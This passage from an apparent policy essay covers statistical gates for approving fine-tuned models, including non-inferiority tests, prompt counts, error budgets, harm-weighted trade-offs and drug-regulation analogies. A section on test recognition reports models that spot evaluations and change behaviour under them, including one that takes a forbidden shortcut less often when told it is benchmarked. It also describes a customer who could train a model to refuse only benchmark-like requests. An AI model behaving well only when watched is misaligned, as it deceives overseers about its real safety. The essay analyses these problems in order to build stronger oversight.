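The tuned model is detectably worse than the released model, because the lower bound on the loss, 0.21 points, is above zero. It still passes with a margin of 2 points, since the data rule out a loss that large. It fails with a margin of 1.5 points because, although the measured loss is 0.98 points, the data don't rule out a loss of 1.5.

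If the provider ignored the pairing and treated the two sets of answers as independent, the standard error would be 0.68 points and the upper bound 2.09, so the same model would fail the 2-point margin. In this example, pairing reduces the standard error slightly more than doubling the number of prompts would. The benefit can be larger, as in Kübler and colleagues' example of two models that are each right about half the time and disagree on 10% of questions. Ignoring the pairing there would overstate the standard error by a factor of about 2.2, equivalent to throwing away four-fifths of the data.

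Their own test assumes that the compressed model is just as good as the original and flags it if the data contradict this. A safety gate should check something different. A model that passes their test may still be slightly worse, as they acknowledge, and the test can also flag models that a non-inferiority test would accept. For example, one way of compressing a Llama model with 70 billion weights lowered its accuracy by 0.29 points, with a standard error of 0.14, over about 20,000 questions. Their test flagged this as a real decline. But the upper bound on the decline is only about 0.5 points, so the model would easily pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1 point.

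Some disagreements occur even when the model has not changed. When the Amazon team ran the same model twice, with the setting that should make its answers repeatable, 1.3% of its scores flipped between right and wrong. Different hardware or software raised this to as much as 2.8%. Tiny rounding errors caused the flips, which went in both directions about equally often. A provider should therefore judge a tuned model by how much more often its scores flip from right to wrong than from wrong to right, instead of by the total number of flips.

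The researchers also recommend removing questions that are unlikely to flip. Of 12,032 questions in one benchmark, 5,604 never flipped in ten slightly randomised runs, so leaving them out nearly halved the length of the test with little loss of information. A provider that did the same with harmful prompts would have to adjust the margin. If it removed half the prompts and all the disagreements remained, a loss of 1 point would become a loss of 2 points for the same model.

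### Every category has to pass

Combining all the categories into one test would require fewer prompts, but it could miss a large increase in harmful responses in one category. Suppose a provider has 13 categories, as OpenAI does, with 1,420 prompts in each. Tuning raises the harmful-response rate for self-harm by 10 points and leaves the other rates unchanged. Over all 18,460 prompts, the rate rises by less than 0.8 points. The model would pass a combined test with a 2-point margin, despite giving harmful answers to 142 more requests about self-harm.

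In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) observed losses of this kind in AI systems that improve themselves by rewriting their own prompts. When the system kept any revision that raised the average score, performance on at least one type of task fell badly at some stage in 13 of 30 runs. The average kept rising, and the damage was no longer visible by the final version. No run had this problem when performance on every type of task also had to stay close to its starting level or its best level so far.

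Although the provider tests 13 categories, it doesn't need a stricter standard for each test, because a model must pass all 13 to be approved. If a model is beyond the margin in one category, it can be approved only if that category's test wrongly passes it, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. This holds even if the categories are related. The provider would need a stricter standard if passing any one test were enough for approval.

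*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) proposes a similar rule for updates to diagnostic software. An update must be non-inferior on every measure, such as detecting disease and clearing healthy patients, and better on at least one. A tuned model would have to be non-inferior in every safety category and better at the customer's task. The improvement also needs a confidence bound, because otherwise a customer could accept a real loss of safety in return for an apparent gain that was due to chance.

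### Repeated submissions

Testing more models requires a correction, though testing more categories does not. Suppose a customer submits 20 versions, each slightly beyond the margin in one category. If each has a 5% chance of passing and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 models that were all slightly too harmful. A provider releasing any model that passed an ordinary test would have approved a harmful one 97.5% of the time.

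A customer who keeps trying may eventually pass the test by luck. This could easily happen in a fine-tuning service such as OpenAI's, which encourages customers to try again after a failure.

The simplest correction divides the permitted error by the number of attempts. In the simulation, this cut harmful approvals to 3.0%. With 20 attempts, each test would have an error rate of 0.25% instead of 5% and would need about twice as many prompts. Another option needs fewer prompts. The customer ranks its versions on development data, and the provider tests them in that order and stops at the first failure. This keeps the overall error at 5% without dividing it among the tests. The customer can also choose one version in advance, as in the procedure above.

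A busy service would also want to limit its mistakes over time. Feng and colleagues suggest an error budget, which caps the expected number of bad approvals among recent submissions. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again once the test is old enough. In their simulations, a cap of 0.2 expected bad approvals over a window of 15 time points prevented most of the gradual decline without blocking many good updates.

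That decline is known in drug trials as biocreep, and Feng and colleagues found that it regularly occurred when they compared each update only with the previous one. In simulations by Hamm and Zhang, the largest loss in any category reached half the scoring scale under that rule. Comparing every version with the original kept the loss within a fixed bound, no matter how many updates the system accepted.

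*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that corrections like this budget assume the data always come from the same population. But the harmful requests people send to a model change as they discover new tricks, so old results gradually become less relevant.

Writing thousands of fresh prompts for every submission would be expensive. Hamm and Zhang prove that an evaluator can reuse a secret test set for a limited time if the developer learns only whether each version passed. The reused set must be larger, and the evaluator must replace it after a certain number of approvals. If the provider also named the categories that failed, as OpenAI does, the customer would learn more about the prompts from each attempt, so the provider has to choose between giving useful feedback and reusing its prompts for longer.

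### The number of prompts

Pairing also makes it easy to estimate how large a test must be. If tuning causes no true loss, the approximate number of prompts for one category is:

prompts = share of disagreements × (1.645 + 0.84)² ÷ margin²

The value 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance that a harmless model passes. If the models disagree on 4% of prompts and the margin is 2 percentage points, the provider needs about 620 prompts.

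With 13 categories, 620 prompts in each would not be enough. Each category would have an 80% chance of passing, but if the results were independent, all 13 would pass together only 5.5% of the time. For an 80% chance overall, each category needs a 98.3% chance, which replaces 0.84 with 2.12 in the formula:

| Margin | One category | Each of 13 categories | All 13 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 620 | 1,420 | 18,400 |
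| 1 point | 2,470 | 5,670 | 73,700 |

Both models have to answer every prompt, so the smaller version of the full test involves nearly 37,000 answers. Software can generate and judge these answers, but writing enough realistic and independent prompts is harder.

A model with a small but acceptable loss needs a larger test than one with no loss. If the margin is 2 points and the true loss is 1, the model is half as far from the margin as a model with no loss, and testing one category takes about 2,470 prompts instead of 620. Customers whose models are near the margin would have reason to ask for larger tests, whereas they would prefer smaller ones under a "no harm detected" rule.

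These formulas rely on an approximation that works well when there are dozens of disagreements. Zhang and colleagues also tried a more cautious bound that assumes nothing about how often the models disagree. With 1,840 prompts, it would add 5.7 points to the measured loss, instead of the 0.77 in the example. They tested it on small networks that read handwritten digits, with a margin of 3 points and 35 to 37 test images per digit. Every new version failed, including some that were more accurate on average than the original. The experiment showed that the fallback worked, but with so few images the test was very unlikely to approve any new version.

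Strict gates reject some good changes even when data are plentiful. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) simulated software that screens customers for a lender and repeatedly proposes changes to its own rules. A gate approved a change only if it brought a statistically clear improvement and spoiled no more than 0.5% of the cases the software already handled correctly. It approved 144 of 7,449 proposals, and none of those 144 increased errors on data the gate had not seen. A looser check, which counted only the errors visible in recent cases, let through 309 harmful changes. But in the hardest setting, the strict gate's 0.5% tolerance blocked the correct change in half the runs.

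### Harms too rare to measure

The approximation fails when harmful answers are very rare. Suppose the provider tests 300 prompts about biological weapons and neither model gives a harmful answer. With no disagreements, the formula gives a standard error and an upper bound of zero. That bound is wrong, because testing 300 prompts cannot prove that a model is perfectly safe.

The exact upper limit on the failure rate is the highest true rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures. If the rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*, so after 300 prompts with no failures, the true rate could still be about 1%. The same rule applies to a side effect nobody has seen in a drug trial.

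To rule out a failure rate above 0.1%, the provider would need about 3,000 prompts without a failure. One failure would raise the upper bound to about 0.16%, and the provider would need about 4,700 prompts in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 0.1%. A limit of 1 in 100,000 would require 300,000 prompts without a failure. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, one set of 4,000 trials produced no harmful releases, but they reported, using a slightly stricter interval, that the true rate could still be as high as 0.092%.

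A provider also cannot avoid the problem by setting the margin at zero. A tuned model would then pass only if it was measurably safer than the released model, which is impossible to show if the released model never fails.

### Why half the effect is too much to lose

Drug regulators often derive the margin from M1, the whole effect of the existing drug, and let a new drug lose up to half of it. A provider could try the same calculation, with a version of the model without safety training in place of the placebo. Suppose that version answers 80% of harmful requests and the released model answers 4%:

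M1 = 80% − 4% = 76 points

M2 = half of M1 = 38 points

A tuned model could then answer up to 42% of harmful requests and still count as non-inferior. Even a rule that preserved 95% of the effect would allow a loss of 3.8 points, nearly doubling the rate at which the released model answers harmful requests.

The formula also depends on how often the untrained model answered harmful requests, which makes no difference to the victims. Suppose a second released model also answers 4% of harmful requests, but its untrained version answered only 20%. Its M1 is 16 points, so half the effect would be 8 points instead of 38. The same rate of harmful answers would expose outsiders to the same harm from either tuned model, yet the formula would allow the first model's rate to rise almost five times as much. European regulators made a similar objection to preserving half the effect of a highly effective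 antibiotic.

The margin should therefore depend on how much harm the extra answers would cause. In its simplest form:

extra incidents = harmful requests received × safety loss × chance that an extra answer causes an incident

Suppose a provider's tuned models receive 200,000 requests for help with fraud each year, and 1 in every 1,000 extra harmful answers leads to a fraud that would not have happened otherwise. A loss of 2 points would produce 4,000 extra harmful answers and 4 extra frauds. If the provider could accept at most 1 extra fraud a year, the margin would be 0.5 points. For a category with far worse consequences, the same reasoning could give a margin too small for any practical test to confirm.

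These figures are invented, and the chance that an answer causes an incident would be especially hard to estimate. The provider would also have to decide how many extra frauds are acceptable, as the FDA had to decide how much extra heart risk to allow in diabetes drugs. But outsiders could at least dispute each assumption, which is harder when the margin comes from a conventional fraction.

### A deliberately weakened control

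M1 still helps check assay sensitivity, the test's ability to detect a bad model. If the released model and the version without safety training gave nearly the same answers, the prompts or the judge would be too poor to reveal a loss of safety. Unlike many drug companies, a provider can include this check in every test, because running the version without safety training in a closed environment hurts no one.

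A weak judge can hide a difference as effectively as bad prompts can. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models the same harmful requests with different introductions. A keyword-matching judge found only 1 significant difference in 140 comparisons, while a language model judge found 21. The researchers also ran harmless prompts as a control, and identical prompts gave almost identical results, so random errors in their system are unlikely to explain the differences.

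Even a poor test would detect how much worse a model with no safety training is, so the provider also needs a control whose loss of safety is close to the margin. It could make one by taking the released model's answers and replacing a random 2.6% of them with answers from the version without safety training. With the rates above, the mixture would give harmful answers to about 6% of prompts, 2 points more than the released model. A test with a 2-point margin should approve such a mixture only about 5% of the time. The provider could check this by repeating the random draw thousands of times with the answers it already had.

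One weakness of the mixture is that its harmful answers may be more blatant than a tuned model's. As a second control, the provider could tune a copy of the released model on general instruction data, which usually weakens refusals. Kübler and colleagues used both kinds of check for accuracy. Their test flagged none of four reruns that should have made no difference and all three of the most heavily compressed models. One of those had lost 39 points, so the researchers suspected a bug in the software that ran it.

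### Models that recognise a test

All of these calculations assume that models behave the same way in tests as in use, but many models can tell the two apart to some extent. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time. The model disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, so reading its answers would rarely reveal that it had recognized a test.

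A model's results can change by more than a typical margin when it recognises a test. When Nayan and colleagues told the 35 models that a grader would assess the response, the average share of harmful requests they complied with fell from 18.0% to 13.2%, a drop of more than twice the 2-point margin. But telling the models that the situation was real lowered the share further, to 12.2%. The experiment therefore shows that the way a request is introduced affects models' behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that they behave well only when watched.

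Newer models may react more selectively. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post that its author calls very tentative, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at one task, but in 7% when the prompt added that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same addition made little difference to Fable 5.1's rate, which went from 57% to 53%.

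Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. The tests involved long tasks in which the model met a warning or a restriction. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect on its score, but telling it what the test measured moved the score substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

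A comparison with the released model removes only part of this error. Suppose both models give harmful responses half as often when they detect a test. If the true rates are 4% for the released model and 6% for the tuned model, the provider will measure 2% and 3%, and the increase will appear to be 1 percentage point instead of 2. The error could be larger if tuning changed how well the model detected tests. A dishonest customer could cause this by training the model to refuse requests that look like benchmark questions and to answer the same requests in another form.

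More realistic tests reduce the problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a tool that imitates a coding assistant inside an AI company. The tool substantially reduced how often models considered that they might be in a test. For the hospital's model, the provider could place harmful requests among real-looking clinical notes and use the hospital's own instructions. It could also send each request in both plain and disguised form. If the safety loss was 1 point on the plain prompts and 4 points on the disguised ones, the provider should base its decision on the 4-point loss.

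## Should a larger capability gain buy a larger safety loss?

A non-inferiority test can show that a tuned model's safety loss is smaller than a margin, but someone has to choose that margin. A provider could use the same margin for every customer, or allow a wider one for customers whose models improve more, accepting some extra harmful answers in exchange for a large capability gain.

### A rule with weights and caps

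To trade gains against losses, the provider has to put them in the same unit. Let G be the capability gain and L₁ to Lₙ the safety losses in the different categories of harm. The provider approves the model if it meets two conditions:

w₀G > w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

Lₖ ≤ capₖ for every category k

The weight w₀ is the value of one point of gain. Each other weight is the harm from one point of safety loss in its category. A panel or a preference study could supply these weights. The cap is the largest loss the provider will accept in a category, however much the customer gains. A cautious provider would use the low end of the confidence interval for the gain and the high end for each loss.

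The table applies three rules to four hypothetical models, with only one category of harm. The fixed safety limit is 5% and the fixed allowable loss is 0.5 points. Under the trade-off rule, each point of loss cancels 4 points of gain, and the cap is 2 points. We assume the hospital group's gain shrank from 8 points to 6 when the group began using the model in new clinics.

| Model | Gain | Harmful-response rate before and after tuning | Fixed limit | Fixed allowable loss | Trade-off rule |
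|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital coding | 6 points | 2%, 3% | Passes | Fails | Passes (6 against 4) |
| Novelty app | 1 point | 2%, 2.4% | Passes | Passes | Fails (1 against 1.6) |
| Translation, from a less safe released model | 5 points | 4.8%, 5.1% | Fails | Passes | Passes (5 against 1.2) |
| Legal research | 30 points | 1%, 4% | Passes | Fails | Fails (over the cap) |

Each of the first three models fails under only one rule, and the rule is different each time. The coding model fails only under the fixed allowable loss, which doesn't account for its gain. The novelty app fails only under the trade-off rule, because its users gain too little to justify even a small loss. The translation model fails only under the fixed limit, for a weakness it mostly inherited from the released model. The legal model's gain of 30 points outweighs its weighted loss of 12, but its safety loss of 3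 points exceeds the cap of 2.

### Twenty harmful answers and 120,000 correct codes

These weights treat a percentage point as the same thing for every customer, which it isn't. Suppose, again hypothetically, that the hospital group's model receives 2 million queries a year and that 0.1% of them are harmful requests. The rest are notes to code. With a safety loss of 1 point and a gain of 6:

extra harmful answers = 2,000 × 1% = 20 a year

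extra correct codes = 1,998,000 × 6% ≈ 120,000 a year

One point of accuracy therefore corresponds to about 20,000 answers a year, and one point of safety to 20. The benchmark scores don't show this difference because the provider and the hospital each used a test of 1,000 items.

The hospital gets about 6,000 extra correct codes for each extra harmful answer. Whether that trade is acceptable depends on how much harm those answers cause. Suppose each extra correct code saves $2, making the gain worth about $240,000 a year. The model then meets the first condition as long as the average extra harmful answer does less than $12,000 of harm.

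The next table shows results for three kinds of harmful request, assuming in each case that all harmful requests are of that kind. It also includes a public chatbot with the same number of queries and the same test results, except that 5% of its queries are harmful requests. Tuning the chatbot leads to 1,000 more harmful answers a year and a gain worth $228,000.

| Harmful requests about | Chance that an extra answer causes an incident | Cost of an incident | Yearly harm, hospital | Yearly harm, chatbot |
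|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1 in 1,000 | $5,000 | $100 (passes) | $5,000 (passes) |
| Suicide | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | $200,000 (passes) | $10 million (fails) |
| Biological weapons | 1 in 10 million | $1 trillion | $2 million (fails) | $100 million (fails) |

The benchmark results are identical in all six cases, but the decision changes with the severity of the harm and with exposure (the number of harmful requests the model receives).

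The hospital's result for suicide is the most uncomfortable. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, so the figure is not outlandish. On these assumptions, the provider would approve a model that improved billing even if it expected the model to cause one extra death every 50 years.

That result is also sensitive to the assumed death rate. If 1 in 500 answers led to a death instead of 1 in 1,000, the yearly harm would be $400,000 and the model would fail. With only 20 extra answers a year, the provider would need centuries of data from this customer to tell those two rates apart.

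A cap partly protects against such errors because it does not depend on the estimated chance of an incident. But a cap in percentage points would allow the chatbot 50 times as many extra harmful answers as the hospital. The provider could instead cap the number of extra harmful answers a year. A cap of 100 would allow the hospital's 20 but not the chatbot's 1,000.

### The case for trading

Rejecting the model would also do harm, because it would leave 120,000 more notes a year with the wrong code, which would hurt patients and researchers as well as the hospital. If the extra answers concerned petty fraud, giving up 6,000 correct codes to prevent each harmful answer would be hard to defend.

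Rejected customers might also switch to tuning an open model, where no provider checks the result. Suppose the released model gives a hospital 40 harmful answers a year, the tuned model would give 60, and a tuned open model with weaker safeguards would give 200. Rejecting the tuned model prevents 20 harmful answers if the hospital stays with the released model, but adds 140 if it switches to the open model. If the provider rejected many such hospitals and more than one in eight switched, its rejections would increase the total number of harmful answers.

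Opponents can reply that a hosted service is not necessarily safer. Stanford HAI argued in a 2024 brief that fine-tuning services make closed models nearly as risky as open ones, because researchers removed refusals from closed models as easily and cheaply as from open ones. It also noted that providers might later defend closed models better, perhaps by inspecting all of a customer's data, though this would reduce privacy. The argument for keeping customers on a hosted service therefore depends on whether the provider uses the control it has.

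It also depends on how many customers would leave, and the provider has a financial reason to overestimate this number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a related danger. If companies may consider their competitors' future models when they estimate the risk they add, each could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A provider could reduce this problem by counting only alternatives that customers can already use, and by recording what customers do after it rejects them.

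### The case against

The trade-off rule adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. In the suicide example, the hospital group gains $240,000 and other people suffer $200,000 of harm, which the rule counts as a net gain of $40,000. Koessler and colleagues note that the consent of the people affected can make a risk acceptable, but the relatives of someone who dies have not consented to the risk.

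Supporters point out that societies often impose small risks on strangers, for example by letting people drive. But those strangers usually drive too or depend on people who do, whereas most victims of a harmful answer get nothing from the hospital's coding tool. Supporters also say the customer could compensate victims, but that would work only if a victim could trace the harm to a particular answer from a particular model and then win a claim. Without compensation, a provider could at least give extra weight to harm to outsiders. Doubling the weight would be enough to reject the hospital's model in the suicide example.

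For catastrophic harms, an error in estimating one tiny probability can outweigh everything else in the sum. If the chance that an answer leads to a biological attack were 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 10 million, the hospital's expected harm would fall from $2 million to $20,000, and the model would pass. Nobody can measure probabilities that small. Supporters of trading would rely on the cap here, but a test can't confirm that a model stays under an extremely low cap, because it would need hundreds of thousands of prompts. Excluding such harms from the trade would be more sensible. No gain in coding accuracy would then justify a known increase in help with weapons, and the provider would rely on separate safeguards for whatever the test could not detect.

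Some applicants may also have weaker refusals as their real goal, and would claim whatever benefit earned them the largest allowance. Supporters can answer that a provider should verify the claimed gain and offer larger allowances only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. These checks would protect against casual abuse, but would also make the service slower and more expensive for honest customers.

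### Opioids and harm to other people

Drug regulators seldom have to consider people who never take the drug, but opioid painkillers are an exception. The FDA drafted a benefit-risk framework for these painkillers in June 2019, based on recommendations from the National Academies, according to PharmTech's *FDA Publishes Guidance on Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (2019).

FDA's *Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (2019) expands the agency's usual assessment to include the effects of misuse and accidental exposure on people other than the patient, such as children, teenagers and visitors in the patient's home. The agency would compare these effects with those of other available painkillers, so a new opioid that is as easy to abuse as existing ones may look acceptable even though it is dangerous in absolute terms. A fine-tuning provider makes a similar comparison when it subtracts the released model's harmful-response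 rate from the tuned model's.

The FDA wanted companies to show how people misuse the drug, or similar drugs, outside clinical trials, using surveys, emergency department visits, calls to poison control centres, police data and internet forums. A provider could look for equivalent evidence in reports of abuse and in its own records of how people use tuned models. Without it, the provider would have to guess the chance that a harmful answer causes an incident, which was the weakest number in the hospital example.

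The draft also covers displacement. Some opioids come in forms that are harder to abuse, and the FDA would ask whether such a form might push people towards more dangerous ways of taking the drug. The claim that strict approval requirements drive customers to open models is the same kind of argument. The FDA's approach is worth copying because it investigates displacement for each product rather than treating it as a general reason for leniency.

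The FDA did not say how much pain relief would justify one overdose in a patient's household. The consumer group Public Citizen called the draft "woefully inadequate" because it described general factors the agency would consider instead of telling companies which evidence to submit. The trade publication Citeline pointed out in *Comparative Confusion* that the FDA cannot legally require companies to compare a new opioid with existing drugs, so they could not tell what would happen to an application without a comparison. Under the draft, a new opioid does not have to be better than other treatments. A private provider has more freedom and could refuse any tuned model that adds harm without a demonstrated gain.

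The FDA held a public hearing on its standards for opioids in September 2019, but it had still not adopted the framework by May 2026. It reissued the document on 13 May, according to FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, with the same stated purpose and still as a draft "not for implementation".

Meanwhile, studies that the FDA had required companies to run after approval gave numerical estimates of misuse, addiction and overdose among patients taking opioids long-term. In 2025 the agency told manufacturers to add these results to their labels. It also required a new randomised trial of the benefits and risks of long-term use. FDA commissioner Marty Makary called the deaths of almost a million Americans in the opioid epidemic a "cardinal" failure of public health, Fierce Healthcare reported.

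Opioid regulation is thus a precedent for counting harm to outsiders, but not for calculating how much of that harm a benefit can justify. Even the new figures on the labels cover patients, whom researchers can follow through medical records, but not the people around them. Victims of harmful answers would be even harder for a provider to trace.

### Limits on risk in other industries

A provider could decide in advance how much harm it will accept, instead of judging each customer's benefit. Koessler and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, call such a limit a risk threshold. It combines a severity with a likelihood. In American aviation, for instance, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

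AI companies mostly use capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a company adds safeguards or stops. These thresholds are easier to test, but two that look equally strict may allow very different amounts of harm. The researchers recommend that companies define risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

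They don't want either kind of decision to follow automatically from a risk threshold, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about criminals and terrorists. The hospital example supports this caution because its result depended on whether 1 in 500 or 1 in 1,000 answers led to a death.

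Setting the limit in advance still helps, because a company that has already built a product can easily persuade itself that the risk is acceptable. With the limit fixed, the company will be tempted to lower its estimate of the risk instead, so the researchers suggest using outside assessors and asking different people to estimate each step towards the harm.

Koessler and colleagues support trading in principle, since they accept that greater benefits can justify a looser threshold, but they also show that it is hard to do well. Maritime regulators used airlines' revenue to estimate how much benefit society needs in return for one death in aviation, then applied that ratio to shipping. For AI, revenue would leave out many benefits, such as scientific discoveries. In the hospital's case, the provider's fee would also be a poor measure of the value of accurate medical records.

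Many industries use two thresholds for risk. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the thresholds, a company must usually make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Critics say this standard is vague and can hold back innovation.

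The standard would correct a fault in the trade-off rule, which lets a customer skip cheap protections if its gain is large enough. Suppose a filter costing $5,000 a year would prevent 15 of the hospital's 20 extra harmful answers. In the suicide example, those answers do $150,000 of harm. The hospital passes the trade-off rule without the filter because its gain exceeds the harm, but it could not claim that the risk was as low as reasonably practicable. If the requests were about fraud, the filter would prevent only $75 of harm, and the hospital could reasonably do without it. A provider should therefore require protections that are cheap relative to the harm they prevent before it considers how much the customer gains.

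A limit's scope matters as well as its size. American regulators once set separate risk limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch. In 2016 they replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total nearly unchanged. A provider also needs a limit for its whole service, because risks add up across models that might each look acceptable alone. If it approved 1,000 models like the hospital's, it would expect 20,000 extra harmful answers a year and, in the suicide example, 20 deaths.

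### Adding up different harms

The trade-off rule adds fraud, self-harm and every other category into one sum. Combining risks is a known weak point in how AI companies manage them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that developers' safety policies tend to judge each risk separately and often omit how to combine them or don't state it openly.

Other industries have methods for making such trade-offs. One is a weighted sum, as in the trade-off rule. Another is the "globally at least equivalent" principle, under which an increase in one risk may be acceptable if the company has reduced other risks by at least as much.

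A fine-tuning provider could easily misuse that principle. In the hospital example, one extra harmful answer about suicide causes $10,000 of expected harm and one about fraud causes $5. If tuning prevented one harmful answer about suicide, the provider could allow 2,000 more about fraud and report no change in total expected harm, even though people would face a higher risk of fraud. The provider could limit this exchange by capping fraud, and could also not let an improvement in one category offset harm in another.

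Some harms are also hard to express in a common unit. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish between the financial cost of a cyberattack, physical injury, gradual loss of trust, and violations of rights such as privacy. Putting a dollar value on discrimination would make the sum easier to calculate but give a false impression of precision.

They also ask whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable, but don't answer. Under a rule with caps, it does. That seems right for a tuned model, because the people harmed in one category are rarely the people who benefit from an improvement in another. The rule is also easy to apply, since a rejected customer can still use the released model.

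### Should AI need approval like a drug?

So far the provider has chosen the weights and caps, although it earns money from each approval. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than airlines or manufacturers, decides what rate of catastrophic accidents is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues likewise think regulators have the most legitimacy to set limits on AI risk.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) argues for requiring government approval before AI models are sold. The institute, a British research body, interviewed 20 experts and compared general-purpose AI models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. It concluded that the models were at least as complex as the devices and that their risks might be just as severe. Under its proposal, developers would have to prove that a model is safe, with outside audits and a well-funded regulator.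 Particular applications in high-risk areas would need a second approval. Developers would also have to document foreseeable modifications to their models.

The institute recognised several limits. Compliance could be so expensive that only large companies could afford it. Regulators might depend too much on industry for expertise. The FDA assesses devices for narrow uses, while a general-purpose model has many uses and may have abilities that nobody expected.

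Tuned models fit the comparison with drugs better in one respect. The hospital's model has a stated use, so a regulator could measure its benefit much as the FDA measures a drug's. Its harms, however, are not limited to that use. A health regulator reviewing a medical coding tool would know how to judge its diagnosis codes, but might have little idea how to test whether it gives advice on fraud.

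Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), they argue that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI poorly because the product is hard to define, the possible harms are deeply uncertain, risks can spread from one system to another, and many companies take part in building and using a model. They expect that better tests and experience with other kinds of regulation could overcome some of these problems.

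Fine-tuning worsens the problem of having many companies involved, because the provider supplies the model, the customer supplies the data and sometimes another company runs the service. It partly solves the problem of defining the product, since a frozen set of weights with a stated use is fairly clear, although a customer who retrains every month creates twelve such products a year.

*Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval regulation, but lists steps governments should take before applying it to frontier models. AI Now Institute's *FDA for AI* (2024) reports the views of experts the institute convened, including former officials, doctors and computer scientists. They saw value even in less demanding rules, such as requiring companies to keep better records, which they thought would make companies examine their own practices and help authorities enforce the law afterwards.

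A regulator would struggle to review every customer's fine-tuned model, and few of the models would be worth the effort. It could more realistically set the caps, decide which harms no capability gain can justify, and audit how providers apply the rule. Providers could then no longer loosen the limits for a valuable customer. They would still run the tests and estimate the exposure, so the regulator would need access to the underlying data.

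### What risk would the public accept?

If outsiders bear the harm, their views should influence the caps. Ordinary opinion polls about whether people trust or fear AI can't supply a number because they don't specify a risk or benefit. A useful survey would resemble the preference studies that medical device companies run with patients. It might ask people to choose between two policies, one of which gives hospitals more accurate records but causes a stated number of extra fraud cases a year.

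The respondents would have to be members of the public, and the questions would have to make clear who might be harmed. Researchers would also need to explain very small probabilities, because people may give similar answers for risks of 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million, although the first is ten times as large.

Regulators have sometimes inferred the public's tolerance for risk from its behaviour instead. Koessler and colleagues describe reviews of the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving, and an American comparison of nuclear power with coal. But drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would accept from a stranger's AI model. The coal comparison is closer to the AI case, because people who live near a power station did not necessarily choose it.

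A survey should also cover total deaths, not just personal risk. Many regulators limit an individual's yearly risk of death to 1 in a million. Applied to each of about 340 million Americans, that limit would permit 340 deaths a year. Someone might readily accept the personal risk but still object strongly to the total, especially if a single attack caused all the deaths. Regulators in other industries therefore often set separate limits for events that kill many people at once. For an event with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable likelihood ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year.

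The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests involving the public more directly, through consultations, representative panels or citizens' juries. A jury could hear from the hospital and from victims of fraud, question both about the figures, and recommend a cap for each category. Its members would not need to agree on exactly how much benefit would justify a harmful answer. They might find it easier to identify harms that should never be accepted, whatever the benefit.

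## How could an approval be restricted, monitored and withdrawn?

If a regulator finds a drug too dangerous for general use, it can still approve it for some patients under certain conditions, as the FDA did when natalizumab returned to the market in 2006. It can also withdraw the approval later. A provider could treat fine-tuned models the same way, since a model that is safe enough for a hospital's billing office may not be safe enough for the public.

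### Drugs with conditions attached

The mildest restriction on an approved drug is its label, which states the uses the FDA has approved. The company may not promote the drug for other uses, but doctors may still prescribe it for them. A fine-tuning provider could enforce a limit on use more strictly, because every request passes through its own computers.

The FDA can also require safety studies after approval, such as the trial that revealed tofacitinib's risks. The approval then depends partly on evidence that doesn't exist yet, and the agency has to be willing to act on the results.

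The strictest arrangement is a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS). Congress created these programmes in 2007 so that drugs with significant risks could reach the market with safety measures attached, according to the trade publication Pharmaceutical Commerce. The FDA sets the requirements and the manufacturer runs the programme. Some programmes only give patients information. Drug Topics' *OIG report finds REMS program wanting* explains that others require doctors and pharmacists to complete training or gain certification before they handle the drug. The programme for isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, has also required every patient to join a registry. Patients who could become pregnant have needed regular negative pregnancy tests before a pharmacist could supply the drug.

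### Do the restrictions work?

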